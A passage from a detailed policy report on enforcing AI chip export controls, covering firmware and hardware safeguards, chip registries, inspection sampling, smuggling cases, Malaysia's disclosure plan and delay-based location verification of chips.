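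The weakness against physical access is better established, and it follows from the features' original purpose. Confidential computing protects a customer from the data center's software and assumes that someone is guarding the building, but in export enforcement the suspect may own the building. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that the H100's protections could not withstand an adversary with physical access to the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues reached the same conclusion about trusted execution environments in general. Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential computing.

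How much this matters depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to evade a rule to look mostly for software flaws, and secure boot and signed firmware are a reasonable defense against those. Well-funded groups could also attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, and even a state could hardly do this to so many one at a time. Ansari concluded that tamper evidence, on the model of nuclear inspections, is a more sensible standard than tamper-proofing. That seems right for a treaty, or for customers who have agreed to inspections. But tamper evidence does little about smuggled chips, which no inspector will see, so their hardware has to resist tampering or respond to it by itself.

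Sealing an AI chip in a protective case is also harder than sealing a bank card. O'Gara and colleagues note that much tampering research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and its case has to let the heat out. A case may also keep technicians from making repairs, and false alarms add up in a large cluster. If each case gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day. The US government has a four-level standard for security processors, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) found no standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips, so a regulator could not simply cite an existing one.

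### Firmware updates or new silicon

Engineering work since 2023 partly supports both Muehlhauser's hopes for firmware updates and Matheny's view of embedded controls as a long-term project.

Petrie designed a simple operating license that Nvidia could deliver as a firmware update. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. In the best case, the update could reach new and previously sold chips within a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. He acknowledged that these were rough guesses, because the chips' design details are not public.

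Security features that require new silicon take even longer to have an effect, because old chips remain in use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates one to four years to add the features to all leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's figures, for the new generation to make the old one useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, chips without the features would drop out of frontier training between late 2030 and late 2034. By then, at the rates of algorithmic progress in the previous section, a threshold set today with a tenfold margin would probably have stopped working.

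A firmware update adds no parts to the chip, but it requires the manufacturer's help because secure boot rejects firmware without a valid signature. Hardware features take up space on the chip, though perhaps not much. In Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each check for a valid authorization. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thought 40,000 transistors would be a tight limit if each block also had to resist physical attack. Petrie and Aarne guessed that a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent would normally be a significant burden, and that the threshold would be 5 percent where regulations required the feature.

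The blocks are scattered for security. A firmware license relies on the chip's existing protection, so an attacker may need to defeat only one component, while Petrie's later design has thousands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts firmware's weaker protection on the grounds that the protection only has to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne also describe adding hardware to existing chips, for example by replacing the network card with a secure version. This would be faster than redesigning the chip, but an attacker might find the added part easier to separate from the chip.

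For chips already sold, the main difficulty is getting owners to install the update. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips, with attestation to prove compliance. That might persuade the data center in Malaysia if it plans to buy again, but not a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and can leave the old firmware in place.

Nvidia has tried a software limit before. During the graphics-card shortage of early 2021, it wanted to keep gaming cards for gamers, so it sold the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit. It improved the limiter on later cards, but by mid-2022 mining software could mine on them at full speed.

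An operating license would be simpler than the mining limiter in one respect because, as Petrie pointed out, it does not need to distinguish one kind of work from another. But signature checks do not protect against a manufacturer's own mistakes. Petrie warned that if a manufacturer signed and released a single flawed version of the firmware, owners who had not yet updated past it could keep using it indefinitely. The flaw would also affect every chip that could run that version, whereas a physical attack has to be repeated on each chip.

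## Chip registries, inspections and the evidence on smuggling

A regulator that relies on attestation learns only about chips that respond to attestation requests. To find the others, it needs a registry of which chips exist and who should have them, and inspectors to check the registry against the actual chips.

### What a registry records

A chip registry is an official list of AI chips that records each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners have to report any chip they resell, move, lose or destroy.

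*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed starting the registry at the factory. Fewer than two dozen factories could then make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training, so governments could count the chips on the production lines. They would track the chips through cutting and packaging, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. When a chip reached its final owner, the owner's name would be added to the registry.

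Customs records describe shipments. License applications and export filings give BIS quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. US record-keeping rules generally don't require inventory logs. The exception is for foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance, which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

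A vendor's sales data also stops too early in the supply chain to show who ends up with the chips. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Those companies may sell to one of a few large distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world. Each company knows its own customer but often knows little about who that customer sells to.

In the earlier example, a data center in Malaysia resold a server full of H100s to a company in Shanghai. Customs records would show the server arriving in Malaysia, and the vendor's records would show the original sale, but neither would show the resale. With a registry, the data center would have to report the resale or leave a false entry that an inspector could find.

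A reporting duty would make violations easier to prove. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, at present, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them, though they must not ignore warning signs. With a reporting duty, a data center that sold its chips secretly would have broken the rules even if nobody could trace the chips to China.

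A registry's main weakness is that some chips may never be registered. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and Shavit accepted that governments might not be able to find them all. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they relied heavily on visits to declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program.

### Random inspection

Inspectors do not have to see every chip. Suppose an owner has declared 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 percent. An inspector picks serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips. Each one has a 95 percent chance of being there, so the probability of finding at least one gap is about

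P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

where m is the missing share and n is the number of chips checked. With m at 0.05 and n at 59, P is about 95 percent.

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector needs 299 checks if 1 percent of the chips are missing, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. If 500 chips disappear from a stock of a million, the same chance requires nearly 6,000 checks. Catching a smuggler therefore takes far fewer checks when inspectors sample a suspicious owner's chips, where the missing share is likely to be higher, than when they sample everyone's.

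The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that, under the wider approach, 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. The formula gives a similar answer. If about 2,300 of 5 million chips (0.046 percent) were missing, 5,000 checks would have a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

Shavit designed his inspections to catch forbidden training runs as well as missing chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware would record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Owners would keep records of their training runs and show which run had produced each fingerprint. A computer that both sides trusted would repeat short segments of the run to test whether the records were genuine. Shavit left making this test reliable as an open problem, since researchers had already found ways to fool earlier versions.

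How many chips the inspectors must check depends on the size of the run. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the size of the example in the first section. An owner of 100,000 H100s breaks the rule but spreads the work over a year, to involve as few chips as possible. Shavit's formula works out as follows:

1. Only fingerprints from after the run has passed the limit are incriminating, so the method promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit. The second 6 × 10²⁴ operations take 190 H100s a year at full speed.
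2. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 190 chips will hold at least one from any given month.
3. About 0.18 percent of the owner's chips are then incriminating. For a 90 percent chance of finding one within a month of the run's end, inspectors need to check about 1,270 chips a year.

If the limit were 20 times as high, about 60 checks a year would be enough. Shavit also estimated that policing training runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280. His assumption of 10 million chips already looks low, given the Institute for Progress's figure of nearly 7 million top chips for the United States alone in 2026, and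 the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of chips.

### Counting each chip once

An owner with missing chips might try to show an inspector the same chip twice, or a fake. Several precautions make this harder.

The inspector has to choose the chips to check from the registry, at short notice, because a sample taken from the racks can't include missing chips.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the chip they are shown is the one they asked to see. Shavit proposes that they check its serial number, which many chips carry both physically and electronically, and look for signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could forge a serial number or move a label to another chip. They suggest following up with attestation while the chip is switched on, which can confirm its identity because each chip signs with its own private key.

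A case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 against three men with ties to Super Micro illustrates why this precaution matters. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, the indictment alleges that the conspirators had already shipped servers illegally to China when inspectors came to see them. They allegedly set out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Because the replicas did not work, they could not have signed a challenge, though they would have passed a count of boxes and stickers.

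If an inspector visits one site on Monday and another on Thursday, the owner can truck servers from the first to the second in between. The inspector can prevent this by checking both sites on the same day or by sealing the chips at the first site.

Finally, owners should have to account for chips they report as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If that owner reported 500 destroyed in a year, it should have to hand over the destroyed chips.

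### Inspections compared with other checks

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could put into practice within about a year. One of them, remote location checks, is the subject of the next section. The others compare as follows:

| Method | Cost and burden | When it gives an answer | Evasion it would catch | Effectiveness, as rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
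| Checking export documents | Automation could help, but tracing every resale is impractical | After shipment | Direct sales to prohibited customers by less sophisticated sellers | Low |
| On-site inspection | Labor-intensive and costly | During the visit | Missing chips and replicas | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Cheaper than visits once installed | During live sessions, or continuously | Removal of chips from a known site | Medium |
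| Video tour directed by an auditor | Cheaper than visits, with no cameras to install | During the tour | Missing chips, if the video is genuine | Medium |
| Random return requests | No travel for inspectors, but US posts need storage and trained staff | Owner must ship within 24 to 48 hours | Chips that have left the country | High |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks | Resource-intensive without automated screening | Before the sale | Hidden owners and shell companies | Medium |
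| Audits of those checks | Needs accredited auditors or screening services | After the exporter reports | Exporters who skip checks or avoid asking | Medium |
| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Little intrusion, but needs auditors with local knowledge | Before the sale | Orders that make no sense for the buyer | Low |
| Audits of rented computing power | Providers must compile usage and billing records | Twice a year | Customers who rent more than a limit allows | Medium |

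The two researchers based their ratings on judgment, not tests. They gave on-site inspection their top rating, although the Super Micro indictment describes people preparing to deceive inspectors. That rating seems fair if inspectors test that the equipment works, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, but too generous if they only read labels.

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting a short deadline would suggest, but not prove, that a chip had been in the country all along. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than six hours, so a smuggler might bring one chip back in time. Repeatedly getting randomly chosen chips through customs would be much harder. To limit the cost, BIS could start in a few high-risk countries, such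 as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

Checks before a sale don't show what happens to the chips afterward. They are most useful against a buyer whose ownership is suspicious from the start. A plausible front company would pass, as would an honest data center that later decides to sell its chips.

### How many chips have been smuggled

All estimates of AI chip smuggling to China are indirect. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) gave a best guess of hundreds of chips smuggled in 2023, with the low thousands also plausible. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reported that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have reached China illegally in 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist obtained that range by using public evidence in a probabilistic model, which combines plausible values for each unknown quantity.

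The change of method may explain part of the increase between the two figures. Even 10,000 chips would matter, because one developer with that many H100s could do the training run described in the first section. But smugglers may well have spread the chips among many buyers, who would then have used them for smaller jobs.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also argued that the gap in speed and supply and Nvidia's more mature software give Chinese buyers a motive to smuggle. It added that China has a long history of smuggling US technology and that penalties have been rare. These are good reasons to expect smuggling, but they do not show its scale.

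Epoch AI made its own estimate and named two large uncertainties: how much smuggling has gone undetected, and what share of the missing chips reached China. Undetected smuggling would make a count of known cases too low, but the count could also be too high, because a chip that disappeared in Malaysia may still be somewhere in Southeast Asia.

### Charges and allegations

By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarized in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The charges are accusations, and the chip values in indictments are prosecutors' figures.

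Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports two of the cases as a House committee on China described them. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In the March 2026 case involving the alleged replica servers, prosecutors valued the chips in the billions of dollars.

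One of the three men in the March case co-founded Super Micro. The case caption lists the men as defendants, but not Super Micro or Nvidia. Nvidia responded that it was working closely with customers and the government on compliance as export controls expanded, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips, is at an earlier stage. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. This timeline comes from the joint statement of November 16, 2026, which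 announced no charges and did not identify the chips in question.

A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of Alibaba, on the Entity List. Companies on this list need a license to receive items subject to US export law, and BIS usually refuses it. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote BIS as citing a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. That wording covers what a company might do in future, so the listing is not a finding that any of them smuggled chips.

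Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips. A week before the listing, Megaspeed had said that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly questioned whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks. Nvidia said it had recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

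It is also unclear how much the listing added. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that another rule already brings advanced chips under US law wherever they are made. On that reading, the listing restricts Megaspeed because BIS would now start from a presumption of denial when reviewing any license application.

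### Who would do the checking

Enforcement can move slowly even after an inspection. In the Megaspeed case, seventeen months passed between the visit and the listing, and BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. The delay may have had political causes as well as practical ones. Democratic members of Congress have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the investigation.

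Avellar and Grunewald wrote that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they did not expect the $450 million the Trump administration requested for it for fiscal year 2027 to close the gap. If each inspector could do 1,000 checks, as Shavit assumed, the 5,000 checks in ChinaTalk's estimate would need only five inspectors. But Shavit thought that pace was most realistic if owners brought their chips to a central place. Inspections abroad take longer, and in practice they need the host government's help, as in Singapore. BIS would also need a registry to draw the sample from.

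One way around the shortage is to require importers of certain chips to hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and supervise, as Grunewald proposed in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. This would add inspectors without adding many officials. But auditors would have a reason to please the companies they inspect, so BIS would have to repeat some of the inspections and withdraw accreditation from auditors who missed too much.

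Paying informants is another way. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would offer whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects as a result of their information. A $100 million fine would thus earn an informant between $10 million and $30 million. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the main terms:

- BIS would have 120 days from enactment to open a secure channel for reports.
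- A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, and the informant would receive an update every 30 days.
- Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for lawfully reporting a violation.
- Federal employees could not collect awards for doing their jobs.

Informants could be especially useful against schemes like the one in the Super Micro indictment, because building and labeling replica servers requires people who know what the replicas are for. But the reward depends on BIS collecting a fine, so it may do little to tempt people inside a foreign shell company with no assets. The 60-day deadline would also give BIS more work.

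The whistleblower bill went to the House after the Senate vote. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The whistleblower bill was not among them.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia could collect information that BIS cannot easily get from abroad. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where they are located, and who their operators and large cloud customers are. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by then, and 55 were running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

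Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later sent them abroad. Six days later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of re-exports that broke US rules and needed the shipping manifests before it could act. Malaysia may have known of the re-exports he first described without having proof that they were illegal. His ministry said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that it was checking with customs whether servers imported into Malaysia had since left the country, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

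Electricity use can reveal a large gap between the chips a site declares and the chips it is running. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts, excluding other equipment. If a site that has declared 10,000 H100s draws only 1 megawatt for months, most of the chips are either idle or gone. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argued that power use can't give an accurate chip count. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, so 7 megawatts might mean 10,000 H100s, 7,000 B200s, or 10,000 B200s running at 70 percent of their rated power. Cooling and other equipment make the count harder to estimate, and operators may wait months before installing new chips. A smuggler could also run older servers to hide the drop in power use.

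The plan would be closer to a registry if operators had to report serial numbers and let inspectors check them, but Johari did not say whether they would have to. Without serial numbers, an import count is little better than a customs record. Later in November, he told a newspaper that the reporting requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls (remarks reprinted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The Digital Ministry expected to put a data center bill to parliament in 2027.

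Some operators may not be able to supply all the information. Many rent space and power to companies that bring their own servers, and an analyst quoted by The Straits Times said such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips. Most are also bound by confidentiality agreements. The trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China, which matter under the new US restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies.

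## Verifying where a chip is

An inspector learns where a chip is only on the day of the visit, while an automatic check over the network could run every day without travel. The leading method is delay-based location verification, in which a server in a known place times a chip's reply to a message. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

Brass and Aarne adapted the idea to export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Earlier researchers had developed most versions of the idea for cloud storage, to catch providers that moved customers' data abroad to save money. A chip smuggler has more to gain than such a provider and will try harder to cheat.

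### From a round trip to a distance

Suppose that the Malaysian data center in the earlier examples is near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, and that the verifier has a server in Singapore. The verifier could be Nvidia, BIS or an auditor. Researchers call such a server a landmark. A check on one of the data center's H100s runs as follows:

1. As in attestation, the landmark sends the data center a nonce (a single-use random number), but it also notes the time.
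2. A server in the data center passes the nonce to the chip, which signs it with its private key.
3. The data center sends back the signed nonce. The landmark notes the time again and verifies the signature.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange with new nonces and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can lengthen a round trip but never shorten it. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests 20 repetitions.

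The shortest round trip gives a maximum distance:

D ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

D is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the speed of the signal, t is the round-trip time and p is the time the chip needs to sign. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If t − p is 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

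Each millisecond therefore corresponds to 100 km. If the verifier sets p to 5 milliseconds for signing and the owner manages to sign in 2, the chip could be 300 km farther away than the calculated bound. Setting p to zero is always safe, but it makes the bound looser.

To show that a chip is not in mainland China, the upper bound on its distance from the landmark in Singapore must be smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest part of the mainland. The southern tips of Guangdong and Yunnan provinces are both about 2,200 km away, so t − p must be less than 2 × 2,200 / 200,000 seconds, or 22 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is closer, at about 1,970 km, and ruling it out too lowers the limit to 19.7 milliseconds.

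Over a straight cable, the chip near Kuala Lumpur could reply in 3 milliseconds plus signing time. The chip would still pass if the real cable route were six times as long. In Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, the same chip would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could not shorten this delay by leaving a relay in Malaysia, because the nonce would still have to travel to Shanghai to be signed and then back.

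Radio and laser links carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, the speed of light in a vacuum. With such a link, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could in theory reply in about 17 milliseconds and pass. A verifier can rule this out by using the vacuum speed in the formula, which lowers the limit for the mainland to 14.7 milliseconds. But after experiments with real network times, IAPS thought that correctly placed chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time. Even over a straight cable, a reply from Bangkok to Singapore would take about 14.3 milliseconds, only about 0.4 milliseconds under the limit.

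Brass and Aarne's example also depends on the choice of speed. Messages from a data center in Tokyo took an average of 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way. At fiber speed, this puts a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka, which just excludes China. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a bound of 4,848 km, so a chip there would fail the test. But at vacuum speed, the bound for the Tokyo chip would be about 1,400 km, which includes part of northeastern China, so that chip would fail too.

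### What a slow reply means

A chip's owner can delay replies, for instance by holding each one for 50 milliseconds, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip, or at least its signing key, is near the landmark. A slow reply is inconclusive because it could come from a chip in a forbidden country or from one near the landmark with a bad connection.

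Putting a landmark inside China would hardly help, because a smuggler could delay a chip's replies to it. IAPS also warned that Chinese agents might take over landmarks there and make them report false times.

Honest owners' chips will reply slowly too, because internet traffic often takes detours. In one of Brass and Aarne's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A round trip of 356 milliseconds shows only that a chip is within 35,600 km, and no two places on Earth are that far apart.

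Brass and Aarne proposed a hard time limit. If a chip misses it, the regulator treats the chip's location as unverified and investigates. This removes the advantage of adding delay, but it puts the burden of proof on the owner. That seems reasonable in Kuala Lumpur, with a landmark 300 km away, but less so in a country with poor connections and no landmark nearby.

More ambitious systems estimate a chip's location by combining response times from several landmarks. A cheater can mislead these systems by adding delay. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which attackers did this to shift a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. In another study, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the location by about 700 km.

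Many of these systems also replace the speed of light with a curve of how far a signal normally travels in a given time, calibrated by timing messages between landmarks. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes a curve that about 95 percent of the observations stay under. This gives tighter bounds than the speed of light does, but the other 5 percent exceed them, and someone with an unusually direct cable could exceed them on purpose.

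Telecom companies rent out unused strands in such cables, called dark fiber, for what Brass and Aarne estimated to be $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At those rates, connecting Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdańsk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fiber would not help anyone beat the 22-millisecond limit in Singapore, because that limit already assumes a straight fiber all the way to China.

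The speed-of-light test is harder to use near borders. Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdańsk, so a landmark in Gdańsk could rule out Kaliningrad as a chip's location only if the round trip took less than 1 millisecond. The unsigned plan recommends especially dense networks of landmarks around the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas.

### Accuracy, false alarms and cost

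Published tests suggest that timing can locate a computer to within about 100 km where landmarks are plentiful. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a test in Europe that reached this accuracy with 80 landmarks and one in the United States that had similar results with 450. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Any of these accuracies would be enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai. But the European and US tests used ordinary computers in regions with good networks, and according to the plan, accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

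There is less evidence from AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary" and give no accuracy figure for it. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, promotes a commercial version.

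None of this gives a false-alarm rate for a large fleet of chips. To keep the rate down, the unsigned plan would flag a chip only if several measurements over hours or days looked suspicious. If one check in 20 were too slow for innocent reasons, and the checks were independent, a chip that is where it should be would fail three in a row about once in 8,000 cases. That would produce around a dozen false alarms among 100,000 chips. In practice the checks would not be independent, because thousands of chips in a data center share the same connection. A bad route could make all of them fail every check until someone repaired it.

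The method is cheap if it only has to rule out restricted countries. IAPS thought several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Including the software, the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the IAPS paper but give much higher figures of up to $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Their range is more plausible for a dense network. At IAPS's prices, 450 landmarks would cost up to $2.9 million a year to run.

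Even the higher figures are low compared with the cost of sending inspectors around the world. CSET concluded in September 2026 that timing was the cheapest method allowed under the Chip Security Act, which also allows site inspections and sworn statements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports this conclusion, citing MIT Technology Review.

### Chips that do not reply

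A landmark can time replies only from chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore cannot locate chips during shipping and storage, before a data center installs them. This gap is serious because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, as Transformer reports. If a distributor's server went straight from a Malaysian port to Shanghai, it would never have replied from Malaysia. A regulator would notice the diversion only if it had a registry of the chips sold and a deadline for each chip's first reply.

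A chip may also fail to respond for many innocent reasons. Firewalls normally block messages like the landmark's, so the data center has to let them through. Owners keep spare chips in storage and send others for repair. Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. For these, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* would have owners report any chip they resell or retire.

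Location checks could still make inspections far more efficient. The owner in the previous section declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500. An inspector who picks chips at random needs 59 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Suppose that 600 chips do not respond to location checks: the 500 that were sold and 100 that are in storage or under repair. If the inspector asks to see only chips from this group, two checks give a 97 percent chance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the two methods, with delay checks running continuously and inspectors following up on anomalies.

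They rate the delay method's effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspection. That seems right for chips that have already replied from a data center, but too high for chips not yet installed.

### Protecting the signing key

A fast reply is good evidence of where a chip is only if nobody has copied the chip's private key. With a copy of the key, an ordinary computer near Kuala Lumpur could pass every check while the chip ran in Shanghai.

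The server that connects the chip to the network is another weak point. Most AI chips cannot communicate with a landmark by themselves, so a general-purpose processor in the same server does it for them. If the landmark timed only that processor's replies, the processor could stay in Malaysia and keep replying after the AI chip had left. The landmark therefore has to time a message that the AI chip itself has just signed.

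In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) proposed identifying chips without a key, since someone with physical access might extract the key using ion beams or laser microscopes. Their method relies on the fact that no two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Their program, published in May 2026, makes a GPU's many processing units compete to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. This order differs from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

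If each chip had only one fingerprint, the owner could record it and send it again. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which determines how long each unit waits before joining the race. Each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling a chip. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record.

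Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. Using the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

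These are good results for such a simple method, but 24 chips is a small sample. Tee and Happel acknowledged that they still had to show that fingerprints remain stable after transport and restarts, and at different temperatures. They also did not test whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to forge its fingerprint.

Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. An owner who overclocked the chip (ran it above its rated speed) and finished 1 percent sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km. That is more than the entire limit for a landmark in Singapore. Tee and Happel mentioned overclocking as a risk, but their results cover how well fingerprints match, not how much the running time varies.

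Recording the fingerprints would also take the manufacturer about an hour and 40 minutes per chip, assuming eight runs per seed and 260 seeds, enough for one check a week for five years. For now, the program looks more useful to an inspector standing next to a chip, who doesn't need to measure its distance.

### GPS and other ways to locate a chip

GPS is far more precise than timing, but it works the other way around: the device calculates its own position and reports it. Anyone who can feed it a false signal can therefore make it report a false place. Researchers at the University of Texas once steered an $80 million yacht off course this way without its instruments registering anything wrong. IAPS's figures show how little precision has to do with security:

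| Method | Typical precision | How an owner could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 meters | Send false satellite signals, with equipment costing about $200 |
| Cell towers and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 meters | Imitate or redirect network signals; one demonstration cost less than $120 |
| Round-trip delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Steal the key, take over landmarks or, in some systems, manipulate delays |

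GPS signals also often fail to get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes. A rooftop antenna would solve that problem, and receivers can authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using Galileo signals as an extra check for data centers near borders, though the owner would have to cooperate by installing the antenna.

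Looking up a chip's internet address is simpler still, but Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015) pointed out in *CPV* that users can evade this with proxy servers, which pass on their traffic under another address. A proxy does not defeat a timing check, because it makes the round trip longer.

### Nvidia's location software

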